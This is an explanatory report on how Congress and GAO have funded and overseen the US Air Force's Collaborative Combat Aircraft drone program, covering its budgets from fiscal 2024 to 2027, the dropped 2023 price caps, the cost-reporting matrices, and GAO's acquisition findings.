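# Congressional and GAO oversight of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft

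## What are Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and how has Congress funded them?

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed, jet-powered, semi-autonomous aircraft that the US Air Force is buying to fly alongside its crewed fighters. A pilot in a nearby fighter would direct a CCA, and onboard software would do most of the flying. The Air Force envisions using them for air-to-air combat, strikes on ground targets, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance. It argues that they would enlarge the fighter force at a lower cost than buying more crewed fighters, protect pilots, and help overwhelm dense air defenses such as China's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025).

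In 2023 an Air Force official described plans for an eventual 1,000 CCAs. This notional figure comes from pairing two CCAs with each of about 500 advanced crewed fighters. Officials have estimated that a CCA would cost roughly a third as much as a crewed fighter. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, used the F-35 as the benchmark and hoped each CCA would cost about $30 million or less, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*.

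The Air Force gave initial contracts to five companies in January 2024. In April it kept two, Anduril and General Atomics, to build test aircraft for Increment 1, the first batch of designs. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. On June 17, 2026, the Air Force ordered both into production, with contracts for a combined total of at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Kendall originally planned for more than 100 by 2029. The contracts cover three production lots, and the Air Force has not said how it will divide them. It buys the airframe separately from the mission autonomy software, which carries out a CCA's tasks in flight. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter acquisition, said the Air Force was meeting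 or beating the one-third price goal, but the price is classified, so the public cannot check his claim.

CCAs do not count toward the minimum number of fighters the Air Force must keep by law. The statute defines fighters as crewed aircraft and requires at least 1,145 in combat units. The secretary of the Air Force told Congress in May 2026 that the service had 1,098. Both chambers' authorization bills for 2027 would continue to exclude CCAs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026).

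### The tools Congress has, and who holds them

Two annual laws govern a weapons program. The House and Senate armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and recommends spending levels but provides no money. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 NDAA* notes that the act's funding tables still matter because they show lawmakers' priorities before the spending bill is final. The appropriations committees write the appropriations act, which provides the money. The two groups, known on Capitol Hill as authorizers and appropriators, often disagree.

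Each committee sends its bill to the floor with a written report, whose directions are called report language. Report language is not law, but agencies usually follow it. The joint statement explaining the 2026 spending law, published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, tells the Pentagon that language in both chambers' committee reports "should be complied with" unless the statement overrides it. Committees have used report language to order briefings on CCA.

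Appropriators also control a program through its budget line, the most detailed level at which they set a sum. Under the 2026 statement, the Pentagon needs their prior approval to move more than $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever is less, into or out of any research or procurement line. The limit is $15 million on a research line of $111.4 million, the amount the Air Force requested for CCA that year, and $3 million on a procurement line of $15 million.

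Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets Congress provide one-time mandatory funding outside the annual appropriations acts. The armed services committees draft the defense portion, and the appropriations committees have no formal role in it. Congress first used the procedure to add money for the Pentagon in July 2025, when Public Law 119-21 provided $156.2 billion for defense.

Congress has two agencies of its own that supply it with information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), headed by the Comptroller General, audits federal programs. Committees can assign it work through report language, as House authorizers did in 2025 when they directed the Comptroller General to review the supply of spare parts for fighters. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) gives members nonpartisan analysis and lays out their options, but it does not audit programs. Most of the publicly available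 history of CCA funding comes from CRS papers.

### Fiscal 2024 and 2025

For fiscal 2024, Congress provided $392 million for CCA studies, contract awards and early work to reduce technical risk. This was part of a $2.3 billion budget for Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD), the family of systems that also includes a new crewed fighter, now the F-47. On June 28, 2024, the Air Force reportedly asked Congress to let it shift another $150 million into CCA, a 38 percent increase, because costs were higher than planned. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2024) concluded that costs were exceeding the appropriation and suggested that Congress might want to watch for further growth. The request shows that a program whose main selling point is low cost had misjudged its first budget, in a year when lawmakers had already proposed caps on what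 a CCA could cost. Because the request was for development money, it does not show that the price of each aircraft had risen.

The Air Force requested $557.1 million for CCA in fiscal 2025. House appropriators praised the program but proposed cutting the request by about $25.7 million, to $531.4 million (Montalbano, 2024, *House appropriators want to slightly trim CCA dollars while touting program's success*). Senate appropriators recommended moving CCA out of the NGAD budget line and into its own. When the two programs share a line, the Air Force can move money between the fighter and the drones without having to ask Congress.

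Neither committee's bill became law. Congress instead funded the Pentagon for all of 2025 through a continuing resolution, a stopgap that normally extends the previous year's spending for a few weeks or months. CCA received $711.7 million, $154.6 million more than the Air Force had requested and 34 percent more than House appropriators had proposed. The Congressional Research Service takes the $711.7 million figure from Pentagon budget documents.

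In June 2025, House appropriators also recommended a separate budget line, complaining that the "co-mingling" of the two programs had limited Congress's ability to track the funding during the year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *House Appropriators Want More Transparency for Big-Ticket Air Force Buys*.

### Fiscal 2026, worked through

Published figures for the program's 2026 funding range from $111.4 million to $1.2 billion, and nearly all of them are correct for the funding they include. The Air Force requested $111.4 million in annual research money. It also counted on $678 million from the reconciliation bill, which was still before Congress when the Pentagon sent its detailed request on June 26, 2025. That brought research funding to $789.4 million. Another $15 million in annual procurement money brought the total to $804.4 million.

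Reconciliation therefore accounted for 84 percent of the plan. The annual research line fell from $711.7 million the year before to less than a sixth of that amount, on the assumption that the reconciliation bill would pass. Congress passed the bill on July 3, and the president signed it the next day.

House authorizers and Senate appropriators both backed the annual request. The Senate's authorization bill had $789.4 million for CCA research, the sum of the annual request and the reconciliation money. The bill did not combine the two for the B-21 bomber, which it kept at its annual request even though the Pentagon planned to give that program $4.49 billion from reconciliation. If Congress had accepted the Senate figure as annual money, CCA research would have had almost $1.47 billion, including the $678 million already in law.

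House appropriators proposed $494.9 million, more than four times the annual research request. Air & Space Forces Magazine added the reconciliation money and reported a total of $1.2 billion, up from the $804 million that the Air Force wanted. The committee seems to have copied its figure from the budget that the Air Force had submitted a year earlier, which projected the same amount for CCA research in 2026 and predated any thought of paying for CCA through reconciliation. House appropriators finished their bill before the Pentagon released its detailed 2026 request, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they appear to have worked from the previous year's enacted amounts and projections. The larger sum was therefore almost certainly not a sign of greater confidence in the program.

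The final acts were close to the annual request. The president signed the NDAA, which authorized $0.18 billion, on December 18, 2025, and the appropriations act, Public Law 119-75, provided $0.17 billion on February 3, 2026. Both figures come from the Congressional Research Service, which rounds to the nearest $10 million. Its figures are higher than the Air Force's because they include spares and repair parts. It puts the annual request at $0.18 billion, while the Air Force's own lines add up to $126.4 million. Defense Daily's *USAF Requests $5 Billion for F-47 In FY ’27, $1.5 Billion Increase* puts the annual appropriation at $151 million, with $677 million more from reconciliation. Spares and repair parts may explain the gap between $151 million and $0.17 billion. With the reconciliation money, CCA had somewhat more than $0.8 billion for the year on either figure.

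In the spring of 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the Air Force had spent almost $1.91 billion on CCA since fiscal 2024. That figure appears to be a sum of budgets rather than actual spending, since the $392 million for 2024, the $711.7 million for 2025 and the $804.4 million planned for 2026 add up to $1.908 billion.

### Fiscal 2027

The 2027 request, the largest for CCA so far, would roughly triple the program's funding because it was the first to include substantial production money. The Air Force asked for about $2.52 billion, made up of $1.37 billion for research, $996.5 million for procurement and $150 million in advance procurement for aircraft it would buy in 2028. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the total as $2.37 billion, which leaves out the advance procurement. It also called this the first CCA procurement request, although there had been one for $15 million the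 year before. The Air Force's initial budget documents did not give the number of aircraft to be bought, and there is no public price, so outside readers cannot calculate the cost per aircraft. The magazine estimated that the procurement money would cover around 40 aircraft at $25 million each. It would cover 33 at Kendall's figure of $30 million.

The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the request at $2.58 billion, again including spares and repair parts. Its figures for the two years, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

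| Stage | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual money requested | 0.18 | 2.58 |
| Reconciliation money requested | 0.68 | none |
| House authorization bill | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Senate authorization bill | 0.86 | 2.58 |
| Final authorization act | 0.18 | pending |
| House appropriations bill | 0.49 | 2.54 |
| Senate appropriations bill | 0.18 | no figure by September |
| Final appropriations act | 0.17 | pending |

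The House would authorize about $140 million less than the Air Force requested, a cut of around 5 percent. House appropriators would cut about $40 million, roughly half of it from procurement, for which the House Appropriations Committee's bill summary lists $977 million. Senate authorizers would approve the full request. None of these positions threatens the program, and they differ far less than in 2026, mostly because all the committees marked up the same request this time.

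The Senate appropriators' bill came too late for the September table. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released it as a committee print dated November 15, 2026, marked as a draft for use in preparing the markup. By then, the House had passed its authorization bill, H.R. 8800, on July 22. The Senate Armed Services Committee had sent S. 4784 to the full Senate on June 15, and House appropriators had sent H.R. 9495 to the full House on June 26. At the start of December, Congress had completed neither the 2027 authorization act nor the 2027 defense appropriations act, and the fiscal year had begun on October 1 without a defense appropriation.

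### Why the source of the money matters

An annual appropriations act assigns each sum to a budget line, a published statement explains it, and the Pentagon needs permission from Congress to move much of the money. Public Law 119-21, a reconciliation law, had no such statement, and many of its provisions did not specify whether the money was for research, procurement or construction. So in July 2025 the chairs of the two armed services committees wrote to the defense secretary to explain how they intended the money to be used and to ask for a spending plan. In October the Pentagon reportedly sent a partial, classified plan covering about $90 billion. Appropriators later added a column to their 2026 tables to show where the reconciliation money had gone so far.

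Mismatches between the Pentagon's budget request and the law affected CCA less than most programs. The law set aside $678 million specifically for CCA, the amount the Air Force had assumed. Elsewhere, the Pentagon identified $26.6 billion in shortfalls where the request and the law differed.

The Pentagon argues that the procedure suits one-time increases. Jules Hurst, then its acting comptroller, said in April 2026 that mandatory money also gave the department "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds", meaning when it commits them to contracts. That month, Representative Ken Calvert, who chairs the House defense appropriations subcommittee, told Air Force officials to put priority needs in the base budget or a supplemental request. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that by June, Senate appropriators were casting doubt on whether another defense reconciliation bill would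 pass.

In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to funding defense programs through reconciliation in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. When Congress misses its deadline and passes a stopgap, the stopgap extends annual appropriations but not programs funded through reconciliation. The Pentagon had also obligated only 50 percent of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after it passed. The committee therefore moved nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time mandatory spending into the annual bill, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. It was especially blunt about Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense program, because it thought funding the program through reconciliation threatened its success, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome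 request in draft bill*.

Appropriators have an interest here, since reconciliation gives their work to another committee. The 50 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers all the defense money in the law and there is no separate figure for CCA. The Pentagon has until September 2029 to obligate the funds, so Congress partly allowed for a slower pace. A stopgap also does not take away reconciliation money that is already in law, so the $678 million for CCA was legally available in the autumn of 2025 while the rest of the Pentagon waited for its annual appropriation.

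The point about stopgaps is the stronger one, and it applies to CCA even though the Air Force put its whole 2027 request into the annual bills. A stopgap generally holds a program near its previous annual level, which for CCA is the $0.17 billion in Public Law 119-75. The other four-fifths of its 2026 money, $678 million, came from a source that no stopgap renews, though whatever is left of it can fill part of the gap. The Air Force signed CCA production contracts in June, but until Congress passes a full-year act or makes an exception, the program's annual funding starts at about a fifteenth of the $2.58 billion request.

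## What limits, reports and briefings has Congress asked for?

Congress has attached few conditions to CCA funding. The strictest proposal came in June 2023, when the House Armed Services Committee added ceilings on the price of each CCA to its fiscal 2024 authorization bill. House and Senate negotiators removed the ceilings six months later, and lawmakers have mostly asked for information since then.

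### The price caps of 2023

The caps came from the subcommittee on tactical air and land forces, led by Representative Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican. Section 218 of the House's bill would have required the Air Force and the Navy to sort every CCA they bought into one of three classes, based on how readily they could accept losing it.

| Class | Definition in the bill | Cap per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
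| Expendable | Designed not to return from its mission; an acceptable combat loss | $3 million |
| Attritable | Designed for repeated missions but may not return; an occasional combat loss | $10 million |
| Exquisite | Designed to return from every mission; not an acceptable combat loss | $25 million |

The caps applied to flyaway cost, which is roughly the price of a finished aircraft without development, spare parts or support. The bill counted onboard mission systems in that price, so the services could not have met a cap by buying the sensors separately. The same wording might also have covered the mission autonomy software.

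In Defense One's *Air Force bristles at congressional cost limits for robot wingmen* (2023), Wittman argued that the Pentagon intends programs to be affordable when it starts them, then buys fewer items than planned because requirements grow and the purchasing process is complicated. He wanted safeguards so the services could buy the drones in large numbers.

The caps were far below what the Air Force expected to pay. Kendall had suggested a unit cost of $20 million, according to Defense Daily's *HASC CCA Proposal Would Require Significant Unit Cost Drop*. In November 2023 he put the price at between a quarter and a third of an F-35's, which The War Zone's *Loyal Wingman Drone Cost, Capability Concerns Emerge In Defense Bill* calculated as roughly $20.5 million to $27.5 million. Only the exquisite cap came near that range, and both the range's upper end and the $30 million Kendall used elsewhere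 as a benchmark exceeded it.

The definitions also made things harder for the Air Force. Kendall said CCAs were not expendable, but that the service could lose a fraction of them without much effect on operations. That is close to the bill's definition of attritable, which carried a $10 million cap, about half the lowest estimate. To qualify for the $25 million cap, the Air Force would have had to classify CCAs as aircraft it could not accept losing, which would have undercut its main argument for buying them.

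Kendall told reporters in September 2023 that he was "very opposed" to the targets and did not know where the categories came from. Wittman said the categories came from the Air Force, which had since abandoned them, and that his subcommittee had set the figures after discussions with the service. By then the Air Force was planning two increments. An Air Force official added that the service did not want to limit a program in its early stages, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force ‘Very Opposed’ to Lawmakers’ Proposed Cost Limits for CCAs*. Kendall wanted companies to show what they could build, and why it was worth the cost, before the Air Force chose among them.

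That is a reasonable objection to fixing a price in law before anyone has a design, but it does not address Wittman's concern about what happens to the price afterwards. At the time, the only limit Kendall had set was "a fraction of" the cost of an F-35.

The Senate's bill had no caps, and the conferees (the members who negotiate the final text) removed them in December 2023. Defense Daily's *Authorization Conferees Remove HASC-Proposed CCA Cost Caps* quotes their explanation that both services intended to pursue an aircraft they called Increment 1 instead. The conferees accepted that the services had stopped sorting CCAs by how expendable they were, so the categories the caps applied to were no longer in use. They did not say that the caps were too low or that the Air Force's estimates were sound.

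### What the fiscal 2024 act requires

In U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Section 224* (2023), the conferees kept nearly all of the House's provision except the caps. The president signed the act on December 22, 2023. The section is binding law and covers the Air Force's and Navy's new crewed fighters as well as their CCAs.

Each service must send the defense committees and GAO a set of tables, which the act calls matrices. The first set was due with the fiscal 2025 budget request, and an update was due within 180 days. Each later annual budget request must come with an update, followed by another within 180 days. The requirement has no end date.

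One matrix tracks progress in six-month steps under ten headings, including the readiness of major components, design and software maturity, manufacturing, flight tests, reliability and ease of maintenance. The cost matrices divide spending on development and early production among 17 headings, from the air vehicle and its propulsion to government testing and initial spares. The service must give both its own estimate and the prime contractor's, so the committees can compare them. The first submission is the baseline for later ones, which makes it harder to hide cost growth by resetting the estimate.

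The act requires the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to assess each update within 60 days and identify trends in cost, schedule or performance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Here Is How Congress Plans to Keep Tight Oversight of New Fighters* mistakenly describes this as a sign-off by the Pentagon's comptroller.

The act also requires the secretary of the Air Force to set cost targets for five measures, including the price of an aircraft and the cost of flying it for an hour. For each measure, the service's requirements must state the highest cost it would accept and the lowest it expects to achieve. Congress thus replaced its own ceiling with one that the Air Force sets. The section provides no penalty for exceeding that ceiling and doesn't require anyone to publish the matrices.

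In the report accompanying the act, the conferees complained that neither service had "sufficiently explained" how it could afford enough CCAs to carry out its plans. They directed each secretary to submit a report by May 1, 2024, on how the service defined affordability for aircraft it might lose. They wanted the information unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. The War Zone noted that they also asked whether the Air Force planned to use CCAs to augment crewed fighters or to replace them.

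Eight weeks after the May deadline, the Air Force reportedly asked permission to move another $150 million into the program. Wittman did not return to the idea of caps. In September 2024 he told reporters he had no reservations about affordability, according to Breaking Defense's *Wittman* (2024). His remaining worry was "requirement creep", in which a basic aircraft gains features until it is no longer cheap.

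### Fiscal 2025: engines, open standards and the fighter report

The House committee's requests for fiscal 2025 were milder. In its report on that year's authorization bill, it encouraged the Air Force to consider existing engines for CCAs to save money and reduce risk, but did not require a reply. In the same report, it requested a briefing on how the Air Force and Navy would write modular open systems standards into their requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service, which mentions no deadline. Such standards let a service replace one company's sensor or software with another's without redesigning the aircraft. The Association of Old Crows (2024), a professional society for electronic warfare, lists the briefing request among the items from Wittman's subcommittee.

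The same subcommittee found the Pentagon's use of "attritable" for drones ambiguous and asked the defense secretary for a briefing on what the word means, according to DiNardo's *DOD tasked with defining use of 'attritable UAS'* (2024). A year earlier, the subcommittee had written its own definition with a $10 million cap.

In *Trouble on the Horizon* (2024), the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense urged Congress to go much further by pausing funding for the new generation of fighters until further analyses were complete and requiring a plan to avoid duplicate Air Force and Navy spending on CCA subsystems. Congress increased CCA funding that year. The House committee's request for a briefing on open standards, made before the report came out, touched on subsystems but did not ask about duplication.

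The fiscal 2025 authorization act created one lasting legal duty. Section 9062a of Title 10 of the US Code requires a report every year through 2030 on the Air Force's fighter fleet, with a ten-year plan for its size, replacement, training and upkeep. The first report was due on April 1, 2025, but the Air Force didn't send it until October.

In the unclassified part, which trade publications posted, the Air Force answers the question the conferees asked in 2023 by saying that CCAs will augment crewed fighters, not replace them. The Air Force expects CCAs to fly first with fifth-generation aircraft such as the F-35 and later with the F-47, and it ranks the F-47 and CCAs together as its top priority for modernizing the fighter force. According to the Congressional Research Service, it left uncrewed aircraft out of its fighter totals, including its goal of 1,558 crewed fighters by 2035. Details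 of future F-47 quantities and timelines appear to be in a classified annex. Defense Daily reported that the latest edition refers only to a "theoretical potential" for 1,509 fighters by 2035.

### Fiscal 2026: several briefings and a push for production

In 2025 three committees asked for information on CCAs, all through report language. House authorizers asked for a briefing on the missions the Air Force planned for the aircraft and how those missions would affect cost, schedule and operations. They asked for another on the interfaces between pilots and CCAs, due on December 1, 2025, and a third on the move from prototypes to full-scale production.

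Representative Mike Turner, an Ohio Republican, wrote the request for a briefing on production. The House Armed Services Committee included it in a package of amendments in July 2025, before either prototype had flown. Turner's text strongly supports Increment 1 and says the committee expects full-scale production to follow "as soon as possible" after successful flight demonstrations. It ordered a briefing by January 16, 2026, on the transition to production and the resources needed. It also backed pairing autonomous aircraft with other piloted aircraft besides fighters. Defense Daily's *HASC Wants USAF to Lay Out Plan for Full-Scale Production of CCA* accurately reported the language as a demand for a plan, but the committee had also said it expected full-scale production to follow.

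Turner's text does not define a successful flight demonstration, and flying a prototype successfully does not show how a squadron would fight with it. The text mentions affordability only as a general aim and sets no condition on price. The conferees were more demanding in their 2023 report, which said CCAs could make fighters much more lethal if the services bought them affordably and first demonstrated how they would use them.

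Senate authorizers asked for a briefing on how the F-35, the National Guard and the Reserve would fit into CCA operations, and a report on whether the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit was duplicating other test work. That unit, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, assesses how crews might use the aircraft, while developmental testing takes place in California. The Congressional Research Service describes both requests but gives no dates for them or for the House's briefing on missions.

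House appropriators asked for quarterly briefings on the program's status, the most frequent reporting any committee has sought on CCAs. They also recommend the program's funding, so the Air Force has good reason to comply.

Briefings to committees rarely leave a public document, so outsiders can't easily tell how well the Air Force answered. The Air Force ordered both designs into production five months after the date set for Turner's briefing and less than ten months after the first prototype flew.

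### Fiscal 2027: what counts as a fighter, and two amendments

The main provisions for fiscal 2027 concern crewed fighters and affect CCAs by excluding them. The legal minimum of 1,145 fighters applied only until October 1, 2026, so both chambers' authorization bills would set a new minimum, which would again count only crewed aircraft.

The House-passed bill would require 1,369 combat-coded fighters, meaning those assigned to combat units, by the end of 2030 and 1,558 by the end of 2035. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version includes the 2030 figure. These totals look much higher than the old minimum, partly because the Air Force wants to count backup aircraft and reserves held to replace losses, which it says the old method omitted. Those make up about 15 percent of the aircraft in combat units. Under the old method, 1,369 would be about 1,160, barely above the old minimum.

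Congress's exclusion of CCAs from the fighter count matters because the Air Force was 47 fighters short of the minimum in May 2026, and the 150 or more CCAs it ordered the next month would have covered that gap three times over. The exclusion stops the Air Force from using drones to meet the legal minimum for crewed fighters. It also makes any savings from CCAs harder to realize, since the service must pay for the crewed fleet whether or not it has CCAs. Some analysts think the count is out of date, given how drones have performed in Ukraine and Iran, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask under what conditions CCAs could eventually qualify. The Air Force has told Congress that CCAs will not replace crewed fighters, which leaves it in a weak position to argue for counting them now.

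Two House members also proposed amendments on CCAs. Representative John Mannion (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, sought a report on the Air Force's planned investment in sensors and electronic warfare systems for CCAs, due 180 days after the bill became law. The report would emphasize commercial off-the-shelf technology that the Air Force could buy in quantity, along with survivability and domestic production. Representative Dave Min's amendment dealt with storage and sustainment. The Congressional Research Service had suggested in January 2025 that Congress seek a report on that subject because hundreds of large drones will be difficult to store and move. These issues are more pressing for CCAs than for most aircraft because the Air Force expects crews to train largely in simulation, leaving the airframes on the ground much of the time.

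Mannion's text is a draft dated June 16, 2026, for submission to the House Rules Committee, which chooses the amendments members may debate on the floor. It is unconfirmed whether the House adopted either proposal when it passed its bill on July 22, so for now both are best treated as requests from individual members. An adopted amendment could still be dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

### Has Congress restrained the program or hurried it?

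Congress has mostly encouraged the program, though it probably has not changed the pace much. Turner's language supported a course the Air Force had already chosen, since Kendall had been planning a sizable first order a year earlier. The caps might have led to a smaller or simpler aircraft, or to a long argument over which class it belonged in. The matrices can show Congress that costs are rising, but someone then has to act on that information.

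There are reasonable arguments against the caps. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published a study of the program in 2024. Allen told Breaking Defense that $30 million would be a good price for something ten times better than an F-35 but a questionable one for something a third as good. A cap on price alone does not account for that difference. Allen and Goldston also objected that most discussion of cutting costs focused on giving up performance and lifespan, when the Air Force could use competition to make the industry more efficient. A unit price also excludes development and upkeep, which the measures in the 2024 act at least partly cover.

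Allen's other evidence supports Wittman more. CSIS war games of a conflict with China suggest that most aircraft would be destroyed on the ground, where an F-35 is as vulnerable as a CCA. Allen concluded that the United States mainly needs more aircraft, not one even more capable than the F-35. If Allen is right, a costlier CCA is a worse buy even when it performs better, and the main danger is the requirement creep that Wittman described.

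Congress could cause some of that creep itself. When a committee asks about a sensor or a new mission, the Air Force may take the question as a hint to add it. Mannion's amendment and Turner's interest in pairing autonomous aircraft with other types of piloted aircraft both carry some of this risk. The effect so far looks small, since Mannion asked for off-the-shelf equipment and the House committee recommended using existing engines. Turner's language also carries a different risk, because a rush to full production could leave the Air Force with many aircraft to modify if later testing reveals problems.

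None of the CCA provisions or requests described here would have withheld money until the Air Force met a condition. Lawmakers have proposed similar conditions elsewhere. The House's 2024 bill, which included the caps, would have frozen 30 percent of the Army secretary's office travel budget until the Army submitted an analysis of a planned helicopter, and 75 percent of the funding for a piece of Army software until a report arrived. In 2025 Wittman proposed withholding a quarter of a Pentagon office's travel money over an unrelated delay, in the same package as Turner's language on CCAs. For fiscal 2027, the House committee's draft bill would restrict the Navy's use of uncrewed surface vessels until the service settles how it will operate them, according to Defense Daily.

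## What has GAO said about the program's cost, requirements and autonomy?

GAO appears never to have published a review of CCA, so the public has no independent audit of what the aircraft cost, whether the Air Force has set sensible requirements for them, or how well their software works. GAO has written a good deal about how the Pentagon buys other weapons, and some of that work raises questions about CCA.

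GAO may have examined the program in a restricted report, though there is no evidence of one. The fiscal 2024 authorization act requires GAO to assess CCA, and at least four of those assessments have come due, but none seems to be public. GAO also writes classified reports on uncrewed systems. *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GAO released an unclassified version of a classified 2025 report on the Navy's progress with robotic and autonomous systems.

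### Missing from the annual assessment

The law requires GAO to report on major weapons every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published on July 2, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs, with a combined cost of more than $2.4 trillion. The Air Force chapter has twelve entries, including a hypersonic cruise missile and new engines for the B-52 bomber, but none for CCA, the F-47 or the B-21. The report does cover some uncrewed aircraft, including the MQ-25 and the MQ-4C Triton in the Navy chapter.

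CCA is almost certainly not among the 104 programs. GAO individually assessed all of them except 37 that had already reached full-rate production or initial operational use, and CCA had reached neither.

CCA's cost does not explain why GAO left it off its lists. GAO looks for programs that will eventually cost more than $1 billion in research or $4.5 billion in procurement, including some that the Pentagon has not formally started. When GAO drew up the lists in April 2025, Congress had already provided about $1.1 billion for CCA over two years.

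Secrecy is a more likely reason. GAO leaves out classified programs and some whose details are too sensitive for a public report. The price of a CCA is classified, and HigherGov's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a summary of the program's budget documents, states that contract specifics and other acquisition details are not available at the current security classification. This is an inference, because GAO's explanation of how it chose programs does not mention CCA.

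GAO has not covered CCA in the same detail as the B-52's new radar. It reports that the radar's unit cost rose more than 15 percent above its baseline, that production will start nearly 31 months late, and that the Air Force dropped five of 25 planned capabilities from the contractor's work. It also gives the cost of the software, $164 million, or about 6 percent of the total. With similar figures for CCA, outsiders could check Colonel Helfrich's claim about its price.

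The radar's unit cost also passed a statutory threshold, which required the secretary of the Air Force to notify Congress in May 2025 under a law known as Nunn-McCurdy. That law applies to major defense acquisition programs, which do not include anything the Pentagon buys through the middle tier of acquisition, its route for prototyping or fielding meant to take no more than five years. Whether Congress would receive the same warning about CCA therefore depends partly on which route the Air Force is using.

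### Immature technology and the middle tier

It is unconfirmed whether CCA has ever used the middle tier, so GAO's findings about that route can't be assumed to apply to the program. HigherGov places CCA's research in a budget category for advanced components and prototypes, but that category describes the type of work rather than the purchasing route.

GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs (45 percent) that entered the Pentagon's middle tier acquisition pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. GAO generally considers a technology mature at level 7 of the Pentagon's nine-level readiness scale, when developers have shown a prototype working in realistic conditions. Some programs entered with technologies at level 3 or 4. Of eight programs still on the pathway, seven had technologies that remained immature.

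Eleven programs began without identifying which technologies were critical to their success. The Army did not identify the critical technologies for its XM30 infantry vehicle until seven years after it put the program on the middle-tier route, and several turned out to be immature. The B-52 engine program started in the middle tier and later moved to the traditional route, and the Air Force now expects it to take 14 years in all to deliver an initial capability.

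GAO contrasts the slower programs with the F-15EX fighter, which entered with critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The comparison makes GAO's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because the F-15EX is an updated version of a fighter the Air Force has flown for decades and needed less new development. Some of the slower programs were attempting harder things and would probably have been slow on any route, but they were still a bad fit for one with a five-year limit.

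GAO blames imprecise Pentagon policy. The policy says the middle tier is for capabilities mature enough to prototype or field within five years, not for programs that mainly develop technology. But it also lets programs use the middle tier to mature a capability before moving to another route, and it never requires mature technology at the start. GAO recommended that programs meant for rapid delivery, on the middle tier or elsewhere, begin with only mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO notes that it has also agreed to many earlier recommendations on acquisition policy without fully carrying them out.

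The recommendation could matter for CCA whichever route the program uses, because CCA is clearly meant to be delivered quickly. The Air Force ordered production less than two and a half years after awarding the first contracts. GAO's average for major programs is more than 12 years, but that measures the time until units can use a weapon, a stage CCA has not reached.

The Air Force's purchasing plan resembles part of what GAO wants. In *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, which announced the June contracts, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center describes mission autonomy as "software sold separately" and says the arrangement will make the software easy to update. If the autonomy is less mature than the airframe, the Air Force can keep working on it without delaying the aircraft.

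However, GAO also found that leading companies build complete prototypes and have users test them in operational conditions before settling the design. An aircraft that flies well but lacks dependable mission software would not help a fighter pilot much, and the Air Force could end up storing finished airframes until the software is ready. An auditor would want to know how thoroughly the Air Force had tested the airframes and software together before it ordered production.

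### Requirements, and who can change them

GAO prefers setting requirements by starting with a "minimum viable product", the smallest set of capabilities that users would find worth having. The developer delivers that first and adds to it in later versions. Under the Pentagon's usual approach, officials fix the full requirements years in advance, and the weapon may be obsolete by the time it arrives. Only 16 of the 48 programs GAO examined had, or planned to develop, a minimum viable product that fully met its standard.

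For CCA, this approach could help limit the requirement creep that worried Representative Wittman, because a fixed first version gives officials a reason to defer a new sensor to the next one. But the approach could also make creep easier, because GAO wants requirements to evolve as developers show what they can do, and each new version is another chance to add features. The result would depend largely on whether the Air Force uses later increments to replace existing features or add to them.

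GAO has criticized the Space Force's missile-tracking satellite program for buying new versions before it could learn much from earlier ones. The Space Development Agency, which buys the satellites, awarded contracts for a third batch in December 2025 but didn't expect the first operational demonstration of the first batch until January 2027. The Air Force would run the same risk if it settled the design of Increment 2 before squadrons had much experience with Increment 1.

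In 2025 the military services began rewriting their rules for setting requirements and for managing related programs together as portfolios. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on December 3, 2026, compared their plans with the practices of leading companies. The plans would give users and other interested parties a say in managers' decisions. But the plans did not fully adopt iterative development, in which a product improves through repeated cycles of design and testing, or give portfolio managers enough power to make trade-offs. GAO attributes these gaps partly to reluctance within the services to give managers that power, and partly to the difficulty of integrating requirements, budgeting and purchasing, which the Pentagon has long handled separately.

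GAO directed four of the report's recommendations at the Air Force's aircraft and weapons side. It wants Air Force policy to let portfolio managers divide resources among their programs and decide which to prioritize. Managers would also review their portfolios regularly, revisit broad requirements every year, and judge each proposed minimum viable product by how much it contributes to the portfolio's goals. All four recommendations are still open, but the report is only two days old.

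A portfolio manager with these powers could, for example, decide that the Air Force needed more CCAs and fewer new fighters. The recommendations do not mention CCA. GAO wants managers to have more freedom to make such shifts, but appropriators wanted CCA in its own budget line to keep control of them. A change in Air Force policy would not remove the appropriators' limits, so a manager would still have to ask the appropriators before shifting a large sum.

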